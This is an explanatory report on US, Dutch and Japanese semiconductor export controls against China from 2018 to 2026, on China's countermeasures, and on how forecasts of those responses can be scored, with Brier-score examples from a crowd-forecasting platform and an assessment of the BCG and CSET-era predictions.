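# How well experts predicted China's responses to semiconductor restrictions, 2018 to 2026

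## The restrictions on China's chip industry and what China did, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced computer chips and the machines that make them, and the Netherlands and Japan have partly joined it. The main tool is export controls, rules that forbid selling a product or technology abroad or require a licence for the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American rules. It also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. The early measures targeted individual Chinese companies. From October 2022 the restrictions covered China as a whole, and in November 2026 BIS extended them to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

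China's government has subsidised domestic chipmakers, pressed Chinese firms to buy Chinese chips, barred some buyers from using an American supplier's products and imposed its own export controls on minerals. Analysts, officials, companies and forecasting crowds have been predicting China's responses since the restrictions began. Judging their predictions requires a record of what each side did and when.

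### How a chip is made, and who supplies the means

A chip is a small piece of silicon with up to tens of billions of transistors, the switches that make a computer work. Logic chips do calculations, and memory chips store data, either briefly while the computer is running (DRAM) or permanently (NAND flash).

Engineers first design the circuit, using specialised software that comes mostly from American companies. Many design firms own no factories. Nvidia, the American company whose processors dominate AI, sends its designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The most advanced foundry company is TSMC of Taiwan, and the largest in China is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC).

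The foundry builds the circuit in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film of material, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film, and inspection machines check the result. These machines are called chipmaking equipment. An advanced chip goes through these steps dozens of times. A mistake at any step can ruin the chip, so manufacturers watch their yield, the share of chips that work.

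A node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, labelled with a number such as 28 nm or 7 nm (nanometres, or billionths of a metre). The number once described a physical length on the chip and is now closer to a brand name, but smaller numbers still mean denser chips, which do more work for the same power. The industry calls chips at 28 nm and above "legacy" chips. They are used in cars and household appliances, while the best AI processors need nodes well below 28 nm.

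A factory's lithography machines largely determine how small it can make a chip's features. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the newer generation, use 13.5 nm light and can print much finer lines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and it has never sold one to China. A factory without EUV can still reach small nodes by exposing the same layer several times with a DUV machine, but this takes more steps, costs more and usually lowers the yield.

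A packaging plant cuts the finished wafer into pieces called dies and mounts them in packages with electrical connections. Some AI chips combine two or more dies in one package. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside them and consists of stacked DRAM dies, wired so that data reaches the processor very fast. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron dominate HBM production.

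The chip industry has many chokepoints, which are products that only a few suppliers can make and that others cannot soon replace. According to *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, American, Dutch and Japanese rules in the spring of 2023 together covered nearly every type of advanced chipmaking equipment. Learning to make just one type of machine would help China little, because a chip factory needs the complete set. China had imported more than $350 billion worth of chips in 2020, more than it spent on imported oil. China also had leverage. It bought 26% of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2021, and it held more than 60% of the mining and more than 80% of the refining of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics.

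### A drive for self-sufficiency that began before the controls

China was trying to replace foreign chips well before other countries restricted its access to them. In 2014 the central government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Fund (the Big Fund) with $21 billion. The industrial plan Made in China 2025 followed in 2015, and a roadmap published that September set the goal of basically replacing imports with Chinese products in key industries by 2025. After the plan provoked a backlash abroad, officials stopped talking about it openly, but CSIS found ample evidence that they kept pursuing it.

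Until then the drive was mainly economic and left room for foreign partners. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, an assessment of the controls written about a year after the October 2022 rules, cites a 2000 warning by the Chinese official Hu Qili that an industry developed "behind closed doors" could never establish itself.

The ZTE case changed the priority. ZTE, then China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, had sold equipment containing American chips to Iran in breach of US sanctions. It pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to a $1.2 billion fine, then broke the terms of the settlement and made false statements about it. In April 2018 the US government stopped it from buying American chips. Production stopped and the company was close to bankruptcy within months, until President Donald Trump intervened at the personal request of Xi Jinping, China's leader.

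That July *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, ran a series on 35 technologies that foreigners could withhold from China, seven of which directly concerned chips. The Big Fund received another $35 billion in 2019, and local governments set up 15 chip funds worth $25 billion. In April 2020 Xi told a party commission that China should make foreign production chains more dependent on it, so that it could deter others from cutting off supplies. In July the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Document No. 8, which freed most chip companies from import duties and from tax on their profits, in some sectors for as long as ten years. In October the Communist Party's leadership endorsed a five-year plan that made technological self-sufficiency "a strategic pillar of national development".

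A US official told CSIS that, on a scale of one to ten, China's effort to remove American and allied technology was "already an eleven" before October 2022. Biden administration officials had a reason to say so, since it implied that their own controls had provoked little beyond what China would have done anyway. The dates and sums support the weaker claim that the effort was large and well under way by then, but they cannot show how much the later controls added to it. The money also did not always produce chips. In the first eight months of 2022, 3,470 Chinese chip companies closed, compared with 1,397 in all of 2020, and the authorities arrested several leaders of the Big Fund on corruption charges.

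### The restrictions in order

The right-hand column of the table lists what China did next. Some of these steps also had other causes, and the order of events alone does not prove that a restriction led to the step that followed it.

| Date | Restriction | Chinese response that followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | US bars sales of American chips to ZTE; lifts the ban that July | Studies of foreign chokepoints; companies begin stockpiling |
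| October 2018 | BIS puts Fujian Jinhua, a maker of memory chips, on the Entity List | None specific |
| May 2019 | BIS puts Huawei, China's largest telecommunications equipment maker, on the Entity List | Plan for a blacklist of "unreliable" foreign firms; second round of the Big Fund |
| May and August 2020 | BIS stops foreign factories that use US technology from making chips for Huawei | Document No. 8 (July) |
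| December 2020 | BIS puts SMIC on the Entity List | Rules against the reach of foreign laws into China (January 2021) |
| 7 October 2022 | BIS restricts AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment for all of China | Complaint to the World Trade Organization; partial ban on Micron (May 2023) |
| March 2023 | Netherlands and Japan announce controls on chipmaking equipment, in force from that summer | Licences for gallium and germanium exports (July 2023) |
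| 17 October 2023 | BIS tightens the limits on AI chips and equipment | Licences for graphite exports, announced three days later |
| 2 December 2024 | BIS restricts HBM and more equipment, and adds 140 names to the Entity List | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US, announced the next day |
| April 2025 | US halts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, then allows them again in July | Officials discourage purchases |
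| 30 September 2025 | BIS extends the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies; suspends the rule in November | Broad rare earth controls (October), also suspended in November |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its stronger H200 chip to China | Officials urge firms to use Chinese chips and hold back a large shipment |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to AI chips, and chip shipments to five third countries | Threat of countermeasures |

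The 2020 measures against Huawei introduced a method that most later controls rely on. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American software or equipment. Nearly every advanced foundry uses some, so the US government could stop a Taiwanese company from making chips for a Chinese one. The Dutch government had meanwhile blocked exports of EUV machines to China.

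The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to all of China, whereas earlier controls had applied only to military users and blacklisted companies. Earlier administrations had also raised the permitted level of technology every few years, so that China could advance while staying behind. The Biden administration meant to keep the limits fixed as technology advanced elsewhere. For chipmaking equipment, it set them at 16 nm for logic chips, 18 nm for DRAM and 128 layers for NAND flash. CSIS thought the purpose was to cut off China's access to future progress in AI.

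China's first reaction looked mild. It protested and took the United States to the World Trade Organization. It took firmer steps the next year. In May 2023 regulators barred operators of key infrastructure from buying Micron's products, saying the company had failed a security review. In July they required export licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In August the American chipmaker Intel dropped its $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli company Tower Semiconductor because Chinese regulators had not approved it.

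The allied controls were narrower than the American ones and came later. Japan required export licences for 23 types of technology, and neither its rules nor the Dutch ones name China as a country of concern. CSIS reported that Chinese chipmakers used the months before the rules took effect to buy Dutch and Japanese machines. In late summer 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm chip that, by most accounts, SMIC had made on DUV machines. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, called it "disturbing".

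BIS tightened the limits in October 2023, ending sales to China of the slightly weaker chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. Nvidia then designed an even weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), without which even a well-made AI processor sits idle much of the time because data reaches it too slowly.

In 2025 the US began loosening its restrictions as well as tightening them. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration halted exports of the H20 in April and reversed the decision three months later. In December the president also cleared the H200 for export.

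The affiliates rule was equally short-lived. It extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, to stop them from avoiding the restrictions by trading through unlisted subsidiaries. China announced sweeping rare earth controls nine days after the rule appeared. Trump and Xi met at the end of October, and in November each government suspended its own measure for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the American suspension to 10 January 2027.

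### The rule of November 2026

Under controls on shipments, a Chinese company that may not import an AI chip can still rent time on the same chip in another country and use it over the internet. Chinese subsidiaries abroad may also have been able to buy the chips outright. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a sale to any company with a Chinese parent needs a licence, wherever the subsidiary is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Trump officials disputed whether the rules had ever allowed such sales without one.

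On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on renting advanced chips remotely, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect when it was published on 19 November, while the agency still collects comments. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" chips because an executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" in US regulations. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

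Its main provision requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS decides on applications case by case.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of them. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one. Systems that recommend products or posts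 to users are exempt. Operators that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

A second provision requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. Another provision makes it harder for some foreign chip designers to show a foundry that their product falls outside the controls. The rule also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced.

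The Chinese foreign ministry called the new rule "typical economic coercion" on 17 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry went further the same day and promised unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

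### December 2026

China is short of AI chips. In an interview shortly after the rule took effect, Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research estimated that overseas data centres had supplied about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch*). In China, SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as the AI developer DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

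The new rule had effects within days. Martin Lau, president of the internet company Tencent, said its next generation of AI models could take longer to develop. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site meant to serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-east Asia. These early reactions don't measure how much computing power China has lost, and some come from companies with an interest in showing that the rule hurts.

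Imports of American chips help little. Nvidia, which had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, has stopped shipping the H200 to China, although it holds some US licences. Reuters reported in early November that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter the mainland from Hong Kong.

On 9 November 2026, China extended the suspension of its October 2025 rare earth controls to 10 January 2027, the day the American suspension of the affiliates rule also ends. Talks on a broader trade deal were under way, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). On 24 November, a week after threatening countermeasures, the commerce ministry extended the pause in its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control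 measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

Older controls still apply. In April 2025, China responded to US tariffs by requiring exporters to get a licence for seven other rare earths. The truce never covered these, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China's 2024 ban on selling goods with military uses to the US armed forces also remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

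## How to score a prediction about another government's response

Experts seldom phrase predictions so that someone can score them years later. Checking them against the events of 2018 to 2026 therefore requires scoring rules, and reasonable people could choose different ones.

### What counts, and the five verdicts

A statement counts as a prediction if it has a named source, a date before the outcome and a claim that evidence could contradict. A government's goal counts only if someone forecast that the government would reach it. Chinese planners, for example, may have expected to fall short of their 2015 goal of replacing imports in key industries by 2025. Companies' forecasts count, although a chipmaker that lobbies against export controls has a reason to exaggerate how fast its Chinese rivals will catch up.

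Each prediction gets one of five verdicts. The examples in the table are invented and concern gallium. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in December 2024.

| Verdict | When it applies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The event happened as described and on time | "China will require licences for gallium exports by the end of 2023." |
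| Partly right | One part of the claim came true, but another part, such as the size or the date, did not | "China will ban gallium exports to the United States by the end of 2023." |
| Wrong | Evidence contradicts the main claim | "China will leave gallium exports unrestricted until 2025." |
| Unresolved | The deadline falls after December 2026 | "China will drop its gallium licences by 2030." |
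| Uncheckable | The wording is too vague, the public evidence is missing, or the claim had a condition that never came about | "China will respond firmly." |

"Partly right" is the easiest verdict to abuse, because almost every failed forecast got something right, so the scorer has to say which part failed. An expert who called an event "likely" gets the same verdict as one who predicted it flatly, even though "likely" allows for some chance of error. A prediction that rests on "could" or "may" can't be checked, because those words fit any outcome.

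A verdict of "right" covers only the outcome. The forecaster may have reasoned badly, or may have predicted something that nearly everyone expected.

### Foretell, INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative

Predictions given as percentages can be scored more finely than with a verdict such as "right" or "wrong", but few experts give percentages. One large collection comes from Foretell, a forecasting website that was later renamed twice. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, founded it in early 2020. Anyone who registered could estimate the probability of events in technology and security policy, and the site combined the estimates into a crowd forecast.

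*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes how CSET used forecasts from Foretell, its crowd-forecasting platform. CSET had written three scenarios for 2025, which differed in how tense US–China relations would be and how well the AI industry would do. It could not measure tension directly, so it chose statistics to stand for it, such as the value of US–China trade and the number of Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. It then compared the crowd's forecast of each statistic with a projection of the past trend. A large gap was meant to warn policymakers of a change. About 1,000 people had registered by October 2020, most of them graduate students in relevant fields, so Foretell's record is only a rough guide to how well experts predict.

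In January 2022 the site became part of INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk), which was run by a research laboratory at the University of Maryland and Cultivate Labs, the company that had built the site. Russell (2022) told the forecasters in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* that US officials would now define the questions and that a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for the programme. In February 2024 INFER became the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024), under the policy research organisation RAND. That year RAND asked the crowd about Chinese lithography machines, among other things, and planned to compare the crowd's answers with its own analysts'.

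RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026) still listed the RAND Forecasting Initiative among RAND's activities in March 2026, but by December RAND had shut down the initiative's site, leaving a read-only archive. According to the initiative, 3,433 people submitted 200,901 forecasts over the site's life, and the staff scored 298 of the 409 questions they published. The archive shows how the crowd's odds changed from day to day and how each scored question turned out. It omits individual forecasts, so readers cannot tell from it whether people who knew the chip industry did better than the rest.

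### The Brier score

The site measured accuracy with a formula from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could not improve by announcing something other than what they believed. For a question with several possible outcomes, the score of one forecast is

Brier score = Σ (p − o)²

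Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to an outcome, and o is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for each of the others. The sum runs over all the outcomes. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who was certain of something that did not happen scores 2. The score for a series of forecasts is the average of the individual scores.

Because the errors are squared, a forecaster can expect the lowest, and therefore best, score by stating the probability she actually believes. Suppose she believes the chance of rain is 30%. If she forecasts 30%, she scores 0.18 when it stays dry and 0.98 when it rains, so she expects to average 0.42. If she rounds her forecast down to "no rain", she scores 0 when it stays dry but 2 when it rains, and her expected average rises to 0.60. Any other forecast also gives a worse expected average than 30%. Brier illustrated the score with ten real forecasts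 from a period in which it rained three times. They scored 0.19, compared with 0.42 for forecasting 30% every time, so those forecasters could tell wet days from dry ones.

Brier scores from different sources may not be comparable. For yes-or-no questions, many researchers now count only the error on "yes", which gives a score from 0 to 1 that is half the score from Brier's original formula. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, uses this version.

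Foretell's scoring method also had a flaw. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that participants could sometimes expect a better score by entering a much higher probability than they believed. This incentive may have distorted some of the individual estimates behind the crowd's odds, though the size of the effect is unknown.

### Two questions about chipmaking equipment

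In November 2020 Foretell asked how much chipmaking equipment China would import in 2021. The archive lists the question as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports* (2020). Fifty-nine people made a total of 71 forecasts, which means few of them revised their estimates. The question closed on 1 March 2021, with ten months of the year left. The staff later settled it with customs figures from Comtrade, the United Nations trade database. Imports were between $40 billion and $50 billion, a range the crowd had given a 13% probability.

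| China's imports of chipmaking equipment in 2021 | Crowd's probability (p) | Happened (o) | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $20 billion | 0.07 | 0 | 0.005 |
| $20 to 30 billion | 0.37 | 0 | 0.137 |
| $30 to 40 billion | 0.38 | 0 | 0.144 |
| $40 to 50 billion | 0.13 | 1 | 0.757 |
| More than $50 billion | 0.05 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Brier score | | | 1.05 |

Someone who knew nothing and gave each range 20% would have scored 0.80. The crowd did worse because it put 82% on the three ranges below $40 billion.

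The standard formula gives the crowd no credit for coming close. Its favourite range was next to the correct one, but its score would have been the same if the 38% had been on "less than $20 billion". Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, describe a version for ordered ranges that gives partial credit. At each of the four boundaries between the ranges, it compares the probability that the forecaster put below the boundary with what happened. The crowd had put 7% below $20 billion, 44% below $30 billion, 82% below $40 billion and 95% below $50 billion, and the true figure was below only the $50 billion boundary. The crowd's average squared error is 0.22, against 0.15 for equal odds, so it does worse than equal odds under this version too.

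The same crowd did much better on a similar question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of the combined revenue* (2020). It asked what share of their 2021 revenue the world's five largest toolmakers would earn in China. The five are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and ASML. The crowd gave 44% to the correct range, 25% to 30%, and 29% to the range just above it, for a Brier score of about 0.43. On the version of the Brier score for ordered ranges, the crowd scored 0.05, compared with 0.10 for equal odds on every range.

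One plausible explanation for the difference is that 2021 was a boom year for chipmaking equipment everywhere. American exports of this equipment to all countries rose by 29% that year, according to *Machinery*, a trade review by the US International Trade Commission. A worldwide boom raises the dollar value of China's imports but has little effect on China's share of the toolmakers' sales. The crowd may therefore have understood China's position in the market quite well but underestimated how much the whole market would grow. The high import figure alone also does not show that China was buying more because it feared new controls.

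Two questions are too few to judge how well the crowd forecasts. Forecasters are usually tested for calibration, which means that about 13% of the events they give a 13% chance should happen, and this event may have been one of those. Testing calibration takes many questions, and these two overlapped so much in subject and date that they amount to fewer than two independent tests.

A full season of questions may be too few to separate forecasters of similar skill. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared professional forecasters with AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, but scores varied so much between questions that the lead could easily have been luck.

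Adding Foretell's later questions about China's chip industry does not solve the problem, because the site kept them open until the year in question had ended, when forecasters had already seen most of the monthly figures. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020) argue in *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* that a forecast's quality depends on its timing as well as its accuracy. Judged by accuracy alone, the crowd scored 0.01 on *How many integrated circuit (IC) units will China produce in 2022?* (2022) and 0.12 on the value of American chip exports to China, in *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports* (2021). It did less well on China's total chip imports in 2022, in *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports* (2021). Those imports exceeded $410 billion, but the crowd again guessed too low, giving that outcome only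 a 36% chance even at the end of December, and scored 0.61.

### Where scoring goes wrong

Questions precise enough to check tend to be narrow. Page and colleagues quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and two co-authors, who wrote that this precision rules out "big" questions. Whether China is becoming self-sufficient in chips is a big question. The answer depends on whether one measures the number of chips or their value, and whether one includes chips that foreign companies make in China. An expert who predicts "self-sufficiency" without choosing a measure can later pick the one that best supports the prediction. An expert who does choose one, such as customs data, may predict it correctly and still be wrong about self-sufficiency.

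Many predictions about China are also predictions about the United States. When Foretell opened its question on equipment imports, the US government was still considering further restrictions, and a month later it put SMIC on the Entity List. Anyone who forecast China's imports therefore also had to guess what the US government would do. In 2025, US policy changed before most forecasts reached their end dates. A prediction made that May about how Chinese companies would manage without Nvidia's H20 chip was based on a restriction that ended in July, when the US allowed sales again. If the expert explicitly made the prediction conditional on the restriction staying in place, it can't be checked. If the expert only assumed that the restriction would last, the prediction is scored as written, because expecting a policy to last is part of the forecast.

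Governments also read forecasts. If American officials believe a warning that China will cut off a mineral, they may build up a reserve or drop the measure that would have provoked the cut. The prediction then fails because officials acted on it. Foretell's founders hoped for something like this when they described their forecasts as a possible warning system. They also recognised that people might enter false odds to influence policy, but judged the risk too small to outweigh the benefits. A forecast can also make the predicted response more likely. In *Beyond the Forecast*, Recht (2026) asks whether writing a forecast down is the first step to making it happen. For example, a Chinese official who reads that Washington expects retaliation may conclude that retaliation is normal.

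Claims about causes are harder to score than claims about events. Scoring "Export controls will speed up China's toolmakers" requires knowing what would have happened without the controls, which nobody can observe. China's toolmakers have grown since 2022, but the state was already supporting them. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in 2021, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. For such predictions, the verdict covers only the event, here the growth, and the cause remains open to argument.

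Some outcomes are secret or poorly measured. Chinese chipmakers do not normally publish their yields, and officials often tell companies what to buy without issuing a written rule. Public figures may come from a party with an interest in them, as with the question on China's chip production, which relied on the Chinese government's own count. Even ordinary trade statistics can contain errors, and one such error forced Foretell to cancel the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports* (2020).

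Finally, people remember striking predictions and forget dull ones. Journalists quote the analyst who foresaw a Chinese breakthrough and the executive who ruled it out, while most cautious forecasts get little attention. Project Hindsight's *Metaforecasting* quotes Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner as observing that "accuracy is seldom determined after the fact". No published study appears to score predictions of China's responses to chip restrictions systematically. The sample of predictions assembled below is therefore not random. It favours people who published in English, made definite claims and attracted attention, so the share of predictions judged right is not an estimate of how often experts in general are right.

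## Two views of what restrictions would do to Chinese chipmaking

Most predictions about China's chip industry start from one of two ideas about what restrictions do. On the acceleration view, restrictions make China replace foreign technology with its own (indigenization) sooner, and weaken the American companies that lose Chinese customers. On the chokepoint view, China was already trying about as hard as it could to do this, and restrictions deny it the machines and skills it needs to succeed.

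### Why restrictions might speed China up

Chinese companies long preferred foreign chips and chipmaking equipment because they worked better, and domestic suppliers could not improve much without customers. The government pressed companies to buy Chinese, with disappointing results. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue in CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that the controls made buyers more willing to do so, because a factory that could lose its American supplier at any time has a reason to accept a worse Chinese machine. They think the controls may be achieving what decades of Chinese industrial policy could not.

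Chinese chipmakers may try to stop using American technology merely because they fear future controls. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes flash memory, began doing so in 2019, before any significant US control applied to it. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on this full-time, and YMTC formed new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. Gregory Allen, who describes the case in his CSIS paper on equipment makers, supports the controls, so he had no reason to exaggerate their side effects.

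The controls also changed what the Chinese government pays for. It used to put most of its money into chip factories, assuming they could keep buying Western technology. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell of CSIS, reports that it now spends heavily on research as well. They call the controls "at best a short-term palliative" and think Chinese researchers could leap past current technology, for example with chips that don't use silicon. Their main example of a recovery is Huawei, which seemed to face irreversible decline when the United States cut it off in 2019. Its later Pura 70 phones contained 33 components from Chinese suppliers and only five from elsewhere.

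The best evidence for the acceleration view is the growth in Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market. According to the CSIS paper on localization, the share rose from 10–15% before the controls to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. In etching and deposition machines, it reached 40%.

The controls may not explain all of this rise. Chinese factories were rushing to buy foreign machines in 2023, which held the domestic share down, so part of the later increase may only reflect the end of that rush. The figures are also rough. For 2023, Allen calculated a share of 9.6%, while the research firm Bernstein estimated 15%. The Chinese roadmap of 2015, as Allen quotes it, set a 2025 target of 30% for equipment that makes 20 to 14 nm chips, a much harder goal than 30% of all equipment. Most of the gains probably came in machines for older nodes, which casts doubt on the localization paper's statement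 that China beat the target.

If the acceleration view is right, Chinese suppliers should gain market share faster than they did before the controls, especially in the products the United States restricts most tightly, while American chip companies lose world market share and cut their research.

### The forecast that American chipmakers would shrink

The claim about American companies is the easiest to check, because their trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), commissioned a detailed forecast from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). In *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*, Varas and Varadarajan (2020) started from a "virtuous circle" in the American industry. American chip companies spent 17–20% of their revenue on research, compared with 7–14% elsewhere, and the research led to better products, whose sales funded more research.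 Chinese device makers supplied about $49 billion of the American companies' revenue, or 22%, so losing them as customers could lead to less research, worse products and a further loss of revenue.

The telecommunications equipment industry was a precedent. Lucent, Nortel and Motorola led the industry in 2000, but by 2005 their combined revenue had fallen by 45%. They kept spending 12% of revenue on research, so their combined research budget fell from $12 billion to $6.7 billion. Meanwhile, Chinese companies entered the market with cheaper equipment, and European competitors eventually bought the three companies' remaining businesses.

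Varas and Varadarajan estimated the losses in chips by dividing the market into 32 product lines and asking how easily Chinese customers could replace American suppliers in each. They assumed that Chinese buyers would shift 50–100% of their American purchases elsewhere if a non-American company already had at least 10% of the world market, and that nobody would switch if American companies had more than 90%. Established alternatives to American suppliers existed for 73% of China's demand.

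The forecast had two scenarios. In the milder one, the US government kept the Entity List restrictions of early 2020, and Chinese companies that were not on the list also switched suppliers as a precaution. In the harsher one, the US government banned all chip sales to China. The losses would come within three to five years, and mostly within two or three in the milder scenario.

| Forecast | 2018 | Outcome | Verdict |
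|---|---|---|---|
| Milder scenario: US companies' share of world chip sales falls to 40% | 48% | 50.4% in 2024, 53.4% in 2025 | Wrong |
| Milder scenario: their revenue stalls or falls | $226 billion | $318 billion in 2024, $425 billion in 2025 | Wrong |
| Milder scenario: their research spending falls by $5–10 billion a year | About $40 billion | $76.8 billion in 2025 | Wrong |
| Total ban: their share falls to 30%, and South Korea takes the lead | 48% | No total ban | Uncheckable |

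The association that paid for the forecast is also the source of the figures that contradict it. Converge Digest reported the association's figures for 2024. *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026), by the association's research director, puts the American share in 2025 at its highest since 1984. The actual restrictions were also broader than those in the milder scenario, so American losses should have been larger than that scenario predicted.

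BCG calculated the revenue losses for a world market of 2018's size, but the market grew from $475 billion to $630.5 billion by 2024. American companies would have sold about $252 billion of chips that year with the forecast 40% share, and about $303 billion with their old 48%. They sold $318 billion, so they beat the forecast even after allowing for the market's growth.

The most likely reason is the AI boom, because demand for AI chips in the rest of the world more than made up for whatever American companies lost in China. They might have earned even more without the controls, so BCG could have been right that Chinese customers would turn away. But the spiral of shrinking research that BCG predicted depended on a fall in total revenue, which rose instead.

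The study's forecast for China looks better, but it gives little support to the acceleration view. BCG expected Chinese companies to meet 25% of domestic chip demand in the milder scenario, up from 14% in 2018. The CSIS localization paper puts domestic chips at about 30% of Chinese consumption in 2025, far below the government's goal of 70%. BCG counted only chips that Chinese companies design, and the 30% may cover more than that, so the forecast cannot be checked. Even a perfect match would not show that restrictions sped up China's progress, because BCG thought China could reach 25–40% through its industrial policy alone.

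The argument about lost research has lasted longer than the forecast. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, models a sudden end to all American chip sales to China. It estimates that US companies would lose $77 billion in sales in the first year and cut their research by 24%. Only $9 billion of the lost sales would go to companies in mainland China. South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies would take most of the rest, so a total ban would mainly help America's allies in the short run. This forecast also can't be checked unless such a ban is imposed.

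### Why chokepoints might hold

A month after BCG's study, Khan and Flynn (2020) argued in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that subsidies could buy China chip factories but not the ability to equip them. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had more than 90% of the world market for chipmaking equipment, while China made about 2% of it. They wrote that the machines were extremely complex, few Chinese engineers had experience with them, and the leading companies had a long head start. They added that central planning tended to waste money.

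Khan and Flynn thought China might still catch up if it could keep buying foreign machines. Its factories were only about three generations behind, and progress at the frontier was slowing. They wanted the three countries to stop selling lithography machines that could make chips at 45 nm or below, along with other equipment that China couldn't get elsewhere. But they also wanted the United States and its allies to keep selling finished chips to civilian buyers in China. They worried that a ban would send those buyers to Chinese factories, which was also the main worry of people who held the acceleration view.

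Khan and Flynn predicted that the controls they proposed would cut China's share of the world's chip factory capacity from 15.2% to 10.6% as its existing machines wore out. They thought that without EUV, Chinese factories would not make chips more advanced than 7 nm for the foreseeable future. They also expected toolmakers to lose little revenue in the long run, because the world would need just as many chips and factories elsewhere would order the machines instead. They cited Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, who said that a machine ASML could not ship to one country would go to a customer in another.

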